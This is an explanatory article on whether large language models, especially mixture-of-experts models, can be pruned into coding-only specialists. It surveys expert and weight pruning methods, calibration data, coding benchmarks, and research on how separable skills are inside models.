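# Can a large language model be pruned to a single domain such as coding, and what does it lose?

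## What is pruning, and why would anyone want a coding-only model?

Pruning makes a trained neural network smaller by deleting parts of it. Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla published a version of the technique in 1989, decades before large language models. In domain pruning, developers choose what to delete so that the model keeps one ability, such as writing code, even if other abilities suffer. A programmer who only wants help with code could then run a capable model on a cheaper machine, though that model may be poor at history or French.

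### Weights, layers and experts

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of one, and in code it is often a bracket or part of a variable name. To write a function, the model predicts a token, appends it to the text and predicts again, hundreds of times. It computes each prediction using its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training and normally fixed afterwards. The weights are arranged in layers, a few dozen in most models, and each layer processes the output of the one before it.

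The attention module and the feed-forward network hold most of a layer's weights (*Compressing LLMs with MoP*, 2026). The attention module carries information between tokens, so a closing bracket can depend on an opening one ten lines up. It consists of parallel units called heads. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately, using thousands of units called neurons.

A dense model uses all of its weights on every token, while a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of them. In place of one feed-forward network, its layers have several parallel ones called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few to process each token. The router also assigns each chosen expert a gate value, and the layer adds up the experts' outputs, weighted by these values. The name "expert" is slightly misleading, because nobody assigns the experts subjects, and what one learns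 in training need not correspond to Python, French, or any other category a person would recognise.

Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 40 layers with 256 experts in each, according to its model card, which is reproduced in Unsloth's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B GGUF*. In each layer, the router sends a token to eight of the 256 experts, and one additional "shared" expert processes every token. The model therefore has 10,240 routed experts, and each token uses 320 of them. The "35B-A3B" in the name means that the model has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for a given token.

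All 35 billion weights have to be in memory, because the router may send the next token to any expert. Generation speed depends largely on the active count, because on most personal machines the slow step is moving weights from memory to the processor, and only the active weights have to move. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) lists both counts for several other MoE models. At two bytes per weight, the usual precision for an uncompressed model, their total counts require the following amounts of memory.

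| Model | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory at two bytes per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 256 | 8 | 35 billion | 3 billion | 70 GB |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 46.7 billion | 13 billion | 93 GB |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 160 | 8 | 480 billion | 35 billion | 960 GB |
| Kimi-K2 | 384 | 8 | 1,026 billion | 32 billion | 2,053 GB |

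Kimi-K2 has 22 times as many parameters as Mixtral but only about two and a half times as many active ones. A machine with enough memory to hold Kimi-K2 would therefore run it at a reasonable speed, but almost nobody owns such a machine.

### The case for a coding-only model

People want a coding-only model mainly to save memory. High-end consumer graphics cards have 24 or 32 GB, and even the smallest model in the table needs more than twice that before compression. The memory also has to hold the model's running record of the conversation, which grows with the length of the code being discussed.

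A good part of what fills the memory is of no use to a programmer. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, point out that the best coding models also contain broad knowledge of Roman history and home cooking, most of which a coding assistant never needs. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, argues that MoE models have a large pool of experts because they are general, and that a developer has to hold all of them in memory.

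Expert pruning can save memory, but it does not make a model faster. Jha deleted 128 of the 256 experts in every layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which reduced the model from 36.0 billion parameters (by his count) to 19.0 billion. With both versions compressed to roughly four bits per weight, the full model takes 22.3 GB and the pruned one 11.4 GB, so the pruned model needs a machine with about 16 GB of free memory instead of 24 GB. Jha's pruned models generated text no faster than before because every token still passed through eight experts per layer.

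A second motive, for now mostly a hope, is that narrow systems carry fewer risks, for instance because they lack knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

Pruning a model requires access to its weights. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is an open-weight model, which means Alibaba publishes its weights. They are under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may prune the model. A closed model can be pruned by the company that owns it but not by its customers, who can only send text to the company's servers and get text back.

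### What there is to delete

Deleting half of a model's weights does not necessarily halve its memory, and can even increase it. It depends on which weights go.

The finest-grained method removes the single weights that seem to matter least by setting them to zero. A zero takes up as much memory as any other number unless the computer switches to a format that stores only the remaining weights and their positions. *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models* (Barker, Paraskeva and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of such a format on one weight matrix of OPT-2.7B, a small dense model. A standard sparse format stores a 32-bit column number beside every 16-bit weight, so each remaining weight takes 48 bits. If half the weights remain, that averages 24 bits per original weight, against 16 before pruning, so the matrix needs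 about 1.5 times the memory. The format saves memory only if far more than half the weights are removed, which usually damages the model. On a small NVIDIA device, most of the fine-grained sparse routines that Barker and colleagues timed ran slower than ordinary dense multiplication, even with most of the weights removed. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) describes pruning single weights as giving no reliable speed-up and no reduction in memory requirements.

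A compromise called 2:4 sparsity keeps exactly two of every four consecutive weights. Recording the position of each kept weight within its group takes only two bits, so a group shrinks from 64 bits to 36, or 56% of its original size. But the processor has to support the pattern. Some NVIDIA and AMD chips do, as does Meta's in-house MTIA chip, according to *SpenseGPT* (2026). The paper also notes that the rigid 50% rule causes a noticeable loss of accuracy without extensive training to adapt the model.

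Cutting out larger units avoids all of this. Removing a neuron or an attention head removes whole rows and columns from the matrices, leaving smaller but otherwise ordinary matrices. Barker and colleagues report that keeping half the units takes exactly half the memory, with no position records to store. Engineers call this width pruning. Depth pruning deletes entire layers. The remaining layers still fit together because every layer takes in and gives out data of the same shape. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) reports a 1.56-fold speed-up at a pruning ratio of 37.5%, on standard hardware and without special software.

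Coarser pruning is more likely to remove something useful along with the waste, though. *NIRVANA* (2025) compares methods on Llama-3.1-8B, a dense model from Meta, with half the weights removed. The score is perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower means better prediction. SparseGPT, which removes single weights, scored 30.15, while the NIRVANA method, which removes whole units, scored 48.94. A 2:4 method called MaskLLM scored 12.23, but it needed training on two billion tokens, whereas NIRVANA finished in under two seconds. Whole-unit removal did worse than single-weight removal even though the numbers come from the NIRVANA method's own developers, who had every incentive to make it look good.

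Pruning an MoE model can also remove whole experts, which dense models don't have. Each expert is a self-contained block, so it can be removed by deleting its weights from the file and its row from the router, which then selects eight experts from those that remain. Jha's software copies the remaining experts byte for byte, and the pruned model needs no special format or chip. Expert pruning also applies to nearly all of the model's parameters. Removing half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B cut 17 billion parameters, so the full set must account for about 34 of its 36 billion. For these reasons, most recent work on coding-only models concerns MoE models, and the keep ratio, the share of parts left after pruning, usually refers to experts.

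### Choosing the parts, and repairing the damage

To decide what to prune, engineers run sample texts, called the calibration set, through the model and record how much each part contributes. If the texts are mostly code, the parts that rank highest will be the ones the model uses on code. The set can be small. Jha used 2,047 conversations, about 70% of them related to coding, for a total of 3.15 million tokens. Lasby and colleagues used 1,024 samples for models of up to 110 billion parameters, and around 12,000 longer samples for larger models. Researchers disagree about how to turn these measurements into a ranking.

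One-shot pruning makes a single round of deletions, with no training afterwards. Recovery training, which some papers call healing, trains the pruned model further to repair the damage.

Two other techniques often come up alongside pruning. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can be a small model built from scratch, or it can be the pruned model, with the original as its teacher. In the second case, distillation serves as recovery training. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it in fewer bits, like rounding prices to the nearest pound. According to *Qwen3.6*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running models at home, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B requires 70 GB of memory at 16 bits, 38 GB at eight, 23 GB at four and 17 GB at three. Quantization is therefore the obvious alternative to pruning for anyone short of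 memory. The two can also be combined, as they were in the 11.4 GB model above.

### How to tell whether a model can still code

The cheapest test is perplexity. Take a text the model has not seen, and note the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. With N tokens in the text, the formula is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p )

A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Much of the pruning literature relies on perplexity, but it can be a badly misleading measure of coding ability. When Jha deleted a random half of the experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, perplexity on code improved from 5.38 to 4.82, but the score on a programming test fell from 89% to 31%. He attributes this to the fact that a perplexity test always supplies the true text before each token, so the model's errors don't affect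 its later predictions. When a model generates its own text, it has to continue from its errors, and this one fell into repetition.

Multiple-choice exams have a similar weakness. Lasby and colleagues point out that evaluators usually score them by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, so the model never has to write anything.

So the evidence that counts comes from running the code. Evaluators give the model a programming problem, execute the program it produces, and check the output against tests. The share of problems that the model solves with its first program is called pass@1. Four sets of problems, or benchmarks, recur:

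- HumanEval+ has 164 problems. Each supplies the opening of a Python function, with a description of what it should do, and the model has to complete it.
- MBPP+ has 378 short Python tasks, mostly at beginner's level, described in a sentence or two. In both names the plus sign marks a version with many extra tests, which catch programs that only look right.
- LiveCodeBench takes problems from programming contests and keeps adding new ones, so that evaluators can pick problems that appeared after a model's training ended.
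- SWE-bench uses real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. The model has to find the relevant files and change the code so that the project's own tests pass. Most papers use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that human programmers checked.

These tests differ more than the shared label "coding" suggests. In Qwen's own results, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B score 80.4 and 77.1 on LiveCodeBench, but 73.4 and 17.4 on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen's developers may have favored their own model in the comparison, but that is unlikely to explain a 56-point gap. A pruned model that still completes short functions may well have lost the ability to repair a real project, and a HumanEval+ score alone would not reveal the loss.

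Small differences in score are also hard to trust. One problem on HumanEval+ is worth 0.6 points, and Jha puts the margin of error when comparing two models on it at roughly three to four points either way. Papers in this field routinely report pruned models that beat the original by a point or two, which is almost always noise.

When a model is pruned for coding, its coding ability and its other abilities can change independently. If coding survives and the rest is lost, the result is the specialist that domain pruning aims for. If both survive, the deleted parts were redundant and the result is a smaller general model, which saves memory but doesn't help someone who wanted a narrow model for safety. Pruning can also badly damage both. If coding is lost while general ability remains, the pruning removed the wrong parts. Tests need to measure the model outside coding as well as within it,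 because a coding score alone can't distinguish a specialist from a smaller general model.

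## Is coding ability stored in a separable part of a model?

Domain pruning produces a coding specialist only if the parts a model needs for code differ from the parts it needs for other things. One hypothesis is that each skill in a large model has its own parts, so a developer can keep the ones used for code and remove the rest. The rival hypothesis is that skills are spread across the model and share most of their parts, so removing what the model uses for history also removes something it uses for code.

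Michaud and colleagues explain that if a model's breadth comes from a large set of task-specific mechanisms, strong narrow models should be possible in principle, because someone could transfer the relevant mechanisms to a smaller network. If it comes from a single general algorithm, a narrow model may struggle to match a general one even at its own specialty.

Coding could also have its own mechanisms, spread across the same neurons that the model's other skills use. Pruning deletes neurons, layers or experts, so it can only separate skills that use different units.

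### Why one neuron can serve several skills

A neuron produces a number for each token, and researchers call the neuron active when that number is large. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they are active on a wide variety of unrelated inputs, so a neuron that is active on code may also be active on text unrelated to code.

A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the text, such as "inside a Python loop" or "about cooking". The model represents each feature as a direction, which is a pattern of activity across the neurons in a layer. With n neurons, at most n directions can be at right angles to one another. If there are more features than that, some directions must overlap, and the features can't each have their own neuron.

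A toy layer with two neurons and three features shows why this is a problem for pruning. Space the features evenly around a circle:

- cooking = (1, 0)
- code = (−0.5, 0.87)
- history = (−0.5, −0.87)

Code depends mostly on the second neuron, so someone who wants to keep code and has to delete one neuron will delete the first. Code then keeps 87% of its strength, but history remains just as strong, with the opposite sign to code, and only cooking disappears. Deleting the second neuron would be worse, because code and history would both become −0.5 and be indistinguishable.

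Superposition may not be the only reason features are spread over many dimensions. In some parts of a model, nothing favours single dimensions over combinations of them, so there is no reason to expect features to line up with single dimensions, even when there are enough for each feature to have its own. Whatever the cause, Michaud and colleagues cite studies that extracted individual features from language models and found most of them spread over many dimensions.

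### Do some experts specialise in code?

Experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model are much larger units than neurons, and there is some reason to expect them to divide more cleanly by domain. In a dense model, every training token can adjust every neuron. An expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends to it, so if the router sends code to some experts and history to others, those experts will specialize in different subjects.

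In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) examined whether DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model with 256 experts per layer, uses different experts for different subjects. They ran it on competition maths (AIME 2023), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). They added up the gate values each expert received, then ranked the experts in every layer separately for each subject. The 16 highest-ranked experts were largely different for the three subjects. The top 128 overlapped more, though many still appeared in only one subject's list.

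Some of that increase is due to chance. Two random sets of 16 experts out of 256 share one expert on average, while two random sets of 128 share 64. The top-16 result is therefore more informative. If the same general-purpose experts contributed most in every subject, they should have appeared near the top of all three rankings, and they mostly didn't.

Dong and colleagues then deleted the experts that ranked in the top 128 for one subject but for neither of the other two. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved afterwards.

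| Experts deleted | AIME 2024 (maths) | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.08 | 70.91 | 63.32 |
| Maths-only | 67.33 | 69.19 | 65.27 |
| Science-only | 79.33 | 59.09 | 61.07 |
| Code-only | 78.67 | 71.72 | 55.68 |

Each deletion lowered the score in its own subject by 6 to 12 points and changed the other two scores by less than 2.5 points. The small gains are probably noise, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The pattern is hard to explain if all experts do the same work, so DeepSeek-R1 seems to have experts that matter for code but not much for maths or science.

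However, the model kept 88% of its LiveCodeBench score after losing the experts associated with coding. Either most of its coding ability lies outside those experts, in ones that coding shares with other subjects or in parts that every token passes through, such as attention, or the remaining experts can compensate for the missing ones. In any of these cases, coding would be hard to separate from the rest of the model.

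The test probably understates how much coding depends on specialised experts, because an expert that ranks third for code and 120th for maths counts as shared and stays in the model. But it could also overstate how specialised the "code-only" experts are, because the label means only that maths and science don't rely on them. The same experts might also handle French or legal contracts. Code, maths and science all involve hard technical problems, so a comparison with poetry or history would better show whether a coding-only model is possible.

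The set of experts that a subject uses is at least stable. Dong and colleagues chose the top 128 experts from samples of 1, 5, 25 and 100 programming problems. Five problems were enough to find over 90% of the key experts, and 25 were enough to find 99%. Across four sets of competition maths problems, the top-128 lists overlapped by more than 84%, compared with 50% expected by chance. A small calibration set is therefore enough for pruning. This stability doesn't show that the experts are exclusive to the subject, because a model that used the same 128 experts for everything would have lists that overlapped completely.

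It is also unclear what a code expert specialises in. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a conventional MoE model with 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, and grouped tokens by the experts that processed them. The groups were word types, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Tokens from a single document were scattered over many groups, and most pairs of topics used the experts in similar proportions. If DeepSeek-R1 works the same way, its code experts may specialise in brackets and indentation rather than in programming. Dong and colleagues suspect that very large models with many small experts are different, and DeepSeek-R1 is about 48 times the size of Wang and colleagues' model, so both findings could be right.

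### Shared experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B

In *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) found far more sharing in Qwen3-30B-A3B, another MoE model with 128 experts per layer. They were building a small dense model from the eight best experts in each layer. To test whether the choice of experts depends on the calibration text, they repeated the selection with Wikipedia articles, code, maths, instructions and a mixture of benchmark questions.

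On average, 4.33 of the eight experts selected in each layer were the same for all five kinds of text. Another 2.83 per layer appeared in only one of the five selections. This must be a total across all five, because the reported overlaps between pairs of selections would otherwise be impossible, so each kind of text had an average of just over half an expert per layer to itself. The selection for code shared 75.5% of its experts with the one for maths and 70.3% with the one for Wikipedia. Random selections would share about 6%.

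This seems to contradict the top-16 result on DeepSeek-R1, but the difference may come more from how the experts were scored than from the models. Dong and colleagues added up gate values, so an expert ranks highly if a subject uses it often. Kim and colleagues ignored frequency. They multiplied the router's average confidence when it chooses an expert by the typical size of the expert's output, then favoured experts whose outputs differ from those of experts already selected. Frequency of use probably varies more between subjects than the other factors do, so a score that omits it will produce similar lists for different subjects, and the 70% overlap therefore reflects the selection criterion as well as the model.

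Both studies found that code uses some experts that are rarely used for other subjects, along with many that are. A developer who prunes a model but keeps everything that code uses will therefore also keep much of what the model uses for other subjects.

### Entangled skills in networks without experts

Michaud and colleagues tested separability in a setting where separation ought to be easy. They trained small networks, with two hidden layers and no experts, on an artificial task about parity, which is whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each input had 18 task bits and six control bits, and each control bit had its own three task bits. When one control bit was on alone, the network had to give the parity of its three task bits. When three control bits were on, the network had to give the parity of all nine corresponding task bits.

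The training data contained two families of problems. One used control bits 0, 1 and 2, separately and all together, and the other used control bits 3, 4 and 5 the same way. The families shared no task bits, so a network could in principle have solved them with two separate sets of neurons.

To test this, the researchers tried to keep the network's ability to solve the nine-bit problem from one family while destroying its ability to solve the one from the other. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the error on the problem they wanted to keep, then deleted neurons, starting with those that mattered least. Accuracy on that problem fell quickly. Another 1,000 training steps on it could repair much of the damage. That is too few steps to learn the problem from scratch, so some of the mechanism for solving it must have survived the pruning.

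They then pruned as far as they could while still being able to restore 98% accuracy on the wanted problem. In many of these networks, a little training could also restore part of the unwanted skill. Some neurons mattered for problems in both families. In other networks, pruning removed the unwanted skill permanently. The outcome depended on how many neurons the network had and on its random starting weights. Ordinary training gives a network no incentive to keep unrelated skills apart, so whether it does seems to depend largely on chance.

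A parity network is a long way from a language model, and Michaud and colleagues also ran an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, a small dense model from Meta, with Python files as the wanted domain. Removing every neuron in turn would have taken too long, so they estimated each one's importance with an attribution score:

score of part g = | Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ) · (−θᵢ) |, summed over the weights θᵢ in g

L is the loss on Python text, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The derivative ∂L/∂θᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, and −θᵢ is the change in the weight when pruning sets it to zero. Their product is a linear estimate of how much deleting the weight would change the loss. The researchers scored neurons and dimensions of the residual stream, the list of numbers each layer passes to the next. They removed the lowest-scoring parts and compared the result with removing the same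 number at random.

Pruning by attribution did better than random pruning at first, but recovery training on Python closed the gap. In one run, Michaud and colleagues removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual dimensions. The model pruned by attribution took 5,365 training steps to return to the original loss of about 1.3. At the same step, the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301. They conclude that the model doesn't seem to divide into "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least that attribution scores don't find such a division.

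Equal results from attribution-based and random pruning after retraining don't prove that coding skill had no location in the model beforehand. Thousands of steps of training on Python can rebuild a skill in whatever neurons are left. Choosing residual dimensions by attribution was also close to random, since the logarithms of the attribution scores and of the true effects of removal had a correlation of only 0.05, compared with 0.80 for neurons. Attribution's early lead over random pruning suggests that the skill was at least partly localized.

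Retraining does not always make up for a bad choice of experts. Kim and colleagues compared seven ways of scoring experts, and after training on 300 million tokens the best still beat the worst by 5.7 points on average over five language and knowledge tests. When they replaced the Wikipedia calibration text with maths or benchmark questions, about a quarter of the selected experts changed, but the average score changed by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. In their experiments, the choice of experts mattered much more than the domain of the text used to choose them.

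### Training a model so that its skills come apart

If ordinary training gives no incentive for separation, a developer can add one. Michaud and colleagues used a penalty called group lasso, which they added in a further round of training on the skill they wanted to keep. It treats all the weights attached to one neuron as a group, and the training minimises

L + λ · Σ_g √( Σ_{i in g} θᵢ² )

The square root is the size of a group's weights taken together, and λ sets how much the penalty counts against accuracy. The penalty rewards concentration. Two neurons of size 3 and 4 cost 3 + 4 = 7, while a single neuron of size 5, which has the same sum of squared weights, costs only 5. The penalty also pulls on a small group as hard as on a large one, so it can push a neuron all the way to zero instead of just shrinking it. On the parity networks the procedure went as follows:

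1. Train the finished network for 10,000 more steps on the wanted nine-bit problem alone, with the penalty switched on. Neurons that help with this problem reduce the loss by enough to justify their cost. Neurons that serve only the other family have nothing to offset the penalty, and they wither.
2. Measure again how much each remaining neuron matters to the wanted problem.
3. Delete neurons in order, starting with the least important.

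In their main example, the researchers could then prune many more neurons from the network without losing the wanted skill, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

On Llama-3.2-1B, the benefit of the group lasso penalty was less clear. After training with the penalty on Python files, the model's loss rose more slowly as neurons were removed, but its loss before pruning was slightly higher. Pruning without the penalty, followed by recovery training, produced a good small Python model more efficiently. Group lasso might still be the better way to remove other skills permanently, which was its main achievement on the parity task, but Michaud and colleagues did not measure what any of their Llama models could do outside Python.

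A more direct approach is to decide during training where each skill will go. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this. Normally, each piece of training text produces a gradient, a set of small corrections that spreads backwards through the whole network. Gradient routing multiplies these corrections by a mask that depends on the text, usually made up of ones, which let a correction through, and zeros, which block it. A developer could let code update only one group of neurons and all other text update only the rest, then delete whichever group is unwanted.

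The mask controls only where the model learns. When the model processes text, signals still flow through the whole network, so the coding block could come to depend on features that other blocks compute. The developer also has to label the training text and decide in advance which skills anyone might want to separate.

Wang and colleagues designed EMO, a new kind of MoE model, to avoid using the labels. They assume that the tokens in one document usually belong to the same subject. During training, the router averages its expert scores over each document to select a pool of experts, then selects eight experts from that pool for each token. The pool size varies at random from eight to all 127 experts available to the router, so that the finished model can work with subsets of different sizes. One more expert processes every token.

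Wang and colleagues also had to change how they calculated a standard penalty in MoE training, which makes the router use all experts about equally often. If the penalty is calculated over only a few documents at a time, it pushes tokens from the same document towards different experts, which the pool is meant to prevent. Training was unstable until they calculated the penalty over a much larger batch of documents.

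The resulting model has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them per token. The researchers trained it on a trillion tokens, and for comparison they trained the conventional model described above on the same data. Then, using exam questions on one subject at a time, they kept the experts that the router ranked highest for that subject and deleted the rest. EMO lost about 1 percentage point with a quarter of its experts left and about 3 with an eighth left. The conventional model lost about 10 and 15 points, respectively. Those are large losses for a model that scores 42.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%.

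Wang and colleagues tried selecting the conventional model's experts with a better method, which Dong and colleagues had developed for DeepSeek-R1. It helped when many experts were kept, but performance still fell sharply when few were. Wang and colleagues argue that a model has to learn modularity during training and that selecting experts well afterwards can't make up for its absence. That may be too strong as a general rule, since DeepSeek-R1 still performs well after losing half of its experts. However, DeepSeek-R1 is also a vastly larger model, and keeping half of the experts is a much less severe cut than keeping an eighth.

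EMO's experts also specialize differently. Its tokens fall into groups such as health, news reporting and US politics, while the conventional model's fall into groups such as prepositions and articles. The separation is weaker in early layers than in later ones, which suggests that even a model trained for modularity does some general processing of text before separating it by subject.

EMO seems to perform only slightly worse than the conventional model. The complete EMO model scores 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four of five sets of tests, and slightly higher on MMLU. But both models are weak by current standards, and EMO solves only 12% of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The main tests of its expert subsets used GSM8K and multiple-choice exams, so they don't establish that a small subset could write working programs. They also measured how well a subset does on its own subject,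 but not how badly it does on others.

Most people who want a coding-only model can't train a large one this way from scratch. Wang and colleagues also tried introducing the document pools in a final stage of training on an otherwise finished conventional model. That model showed signs of the same modularity but did less well than the one trained with pools from the start.

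## Can an ordinary dense model be pruned for coding?

A dense model has no experts to delete, so pruning it for coding means removing individual weights, neurons or layers, usually with code as the calibration set. Michaud and colleagues' pruned Llama-3.2-1B needed thousands of training steps on Python afterwards, but the methods below are one-shot, so they depend on choosing the right parts to remove the first time.

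### How the calibration text decides which weights go

The simplest way to choose is to delete the smallest weights. This works badly on large language models, because a few of the numbers flowing through them are about 100 times larger than the rest, and even a tiny weight has a large effect when it multiplies one of those. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a method called Wanda that takes the inputs into account. It gives each weight the score

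S = |w| · ‖x‖

Here w is the weight and ‖x‖ is the norm of the input it multiplies, which is the square root of the sum of that input's squared values over every token in the calibration set. Wanda compares each weight only with the others that feed the same output, and sets the lowest-scoring ones to zero. The share of weights set to zero is the sparsity.

Suppose an output has three inputs and one of their weights must be pruned. The first input is large on code, the second on ordinary web text, and the third on everything.

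| Input | Weight | Norm on web text | Score on web text | Norm on code | Score on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 12 | 2.4 | 12 | 2.4 |

If the calibration set is web text, Wanda deletes the first weight, which is the largest of the three and matters most for code. If the calibration set is code, it deletes the second. Pruning by size alone would delete the third in both cases.

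Wanda leaves the remaining weights unchanged, while SparseGPT, a slightly older and much slower method, adjusts them to make up for the missing ones. Sun and colleagues calibrated both with 128 samples of general web text and removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B. The model's average on seven general tests, none of which involved writing code, fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda, 54.9% with SparseGPT and 46.9% when they deleted the smallest weights. LLaMA-2-70B's average barely changed with Wanda (67.1% to 67.0%), so larger models seem to lose less when pruned.

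### Sub-models for Python, Java, C++ and JavaScript

Puccioni, Farshin and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning*, used Wanda to prune four models to 50% sparsity, calibrating on 128 code samples at a time. Two were models that Meta had trained further on code, CodeLlama-7B and CodeLlama-13B, and two were general models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The researchers measured pass@10, the share of problems for which at least one of ten generated programs works, which is more forgiving than pass@1.

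With the best of the study's Python calibration sets, CodeLlama-7B's score fell from 60.5% to 53.0%, CodeLlama-13B's from 71.0% to 61.0%, Gemma-7B's from 52.9% to 47.1%, and Mistral-7B's from 60.5% to 47.3%. The pruned models kept 78% to 89% of their original scores. General web text was never the best calibration set, for coding or any other task tested. Puccioni and colleagues suggest that Gemma lost the least because of its broad training, but Mistral is also a general model and lost the most.

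They then made four versions of CodeLlama-13B, each calibrated on one programming language, and tested all four on HumanEval problems in every language.

| Calibration | Python | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 71.0 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 67.7 |
| Python | **61.0** | 55.2 | 54.2 | 59.3 |
| Java | 56.1 | **60.1** | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| C++ | 56.0 | 54.2 | **57.1** | 56.3 |
| JavaScript | 56.7 | 55.7 | 50.9 | **60.2** |

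In every language, the matching sub-model scored highest. If the calibration language made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 256 times, so the effect is probably real. But it is small, and the "Java sub-model" is a somewhat weakened coding model with a slight advantage in Java. Mismatched sub-models scored only 3 to 5 points lower on average, and all four sub-models kept about 79% or more of the original score in every language.

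Puccioni and colleagues also argue that different domains use different regions of a model, but their evidence doesn't involve code. They pruned Gemma with different calibration data and found that the weights kept for maths and for translation differed more than those kept for two sets of maths problems. They measured the difference with the Jaccard distance, which is the share of weights kept in at least one version that were not kept in both. They plot this distance for each layer but don't give an overall figure.

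An earlier paper, *Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), compared pruning for domains other than coding. It removed half the weights of LLaMA2-7B for healthcare, for law and for general text. When two of these versions were compared, as few as 35% of a matrix's weights were kept in both. That figure would be 50% if both versions had kept the same weights, and about 25% if the weights had been chosen at random. So even in the matrices that differed most, about 70% of the weights kept for one domain were also kept for the other. The overlap was generally lower in the attention modules than in the feed-forward networks.

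### Coding collapses first at higher sparsity

The right calibration text was worth a few points at 50% sparsity, but at 60% it can determine whether the model can code at all. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with both Wanda and SparseGPT. They compared three calibration sets: C4 (the standard collection of web text), a mixture weighted towards code, and an equal mixture of general text, commonsense questions, code and maths. The table gives the percentage of each original score that remained after SparseGPT pruning at 60% sparsity. The code scores come from HumanEval and MBPP, and the general scores come from trivia questions and a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

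| Model | Calibration | Code | Maths | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | C4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 60.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code-heavy | 59.8 | 21.8 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Equal mixture | 52.3 | 37.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | C4 | 6.3 | 25.8 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code-heavy | 66.8 | 42.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Equal mixture | 62.9 | 68.7 | 73.0 |

When pruned with web text as the calibration data, Llama lost practically all of its coding ability, but its accuracy on two commonsense tests was within three points of the versions with better calibration. Judged by those tests alone, the calibration set would seem to hardly matter, which is roughly what earlier papers concluded.

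Code-heavy calibration preserved most of the coding ability and lowered general ability by only 3 to 4 points. But it didn't produce a coding specialist, because the code-heavy Llama kept about as much of its general ability as of its coding ability. The equal mixture was nearly as good for code and much better for maths. A model that keeps only 60% of its original coding score is also not much use to a programmer.

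The pruning method also matters. With the same code-heavy text, Llama kept 14.7% of its coding score when pruned with Wanda and 59.8% with SparseGPT. The gap was smaller on Qwen (47.4% with Wanda, 66.8% with SparseGPT), but Wanda's simplicity seems to hurt performance more when many weights are removed.

Lighter pruning does far less harm. Llama pruned with SparseGPT, using code-heavy calibration text, kept on average 96% of its scores in code, maths, commonsense and general ability at 30% sparsity, 87% at 40%, 73% at 50% and 56% at 60%.

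### Protecting general ability along with the domain

A coding model still has to understand instructions in English, so a developer can't simply discard everything that isn't code. Zhang and colleagues designed a method called D-Pruner for this problem in 2024. It first runs general text through the model and gives each weight an importance G, an estimate of how much the error would grow without it. It then runs domain text and computes gradients of the loss

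L = L_next + λ · Σ G (w′ − w)²

L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The second term penalizes changes to weights that matter for general text, since w′ is the value a weight would have after a training step. The method never actually takes the step. It uses only the gradient g of this combined loss, and scores each weight by

S ≈ | g·w + ½ (g·w)² |

Apart from its sign, the first term is the linear estimate that Michaud and colleagues used for their attribution scores. The second term is a rough correction for curvature.

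Zhang and colleagues tested D-Pruner on healthcare and legal tasks, not on code. At 50% sparsity, it raised LLaMA2-7B's perplexity on a medical textbook from 5.49 to 6.96, while SparseGPT raised it only to 6.39. On CaseHOLD, a test about US court rulings, a variant of D-Pruner scored 30.6 and SparseGPT 28.4. The unpruned model scored only 28.8, so we can't learn much from this test about what pruning destroyed. The effect of sparsity on medical perplexity is clearer. Perplexity was 5.61 at 30% sparsity and 5.91 at 40%, but 15.2 at 60% and 224 at 70%.

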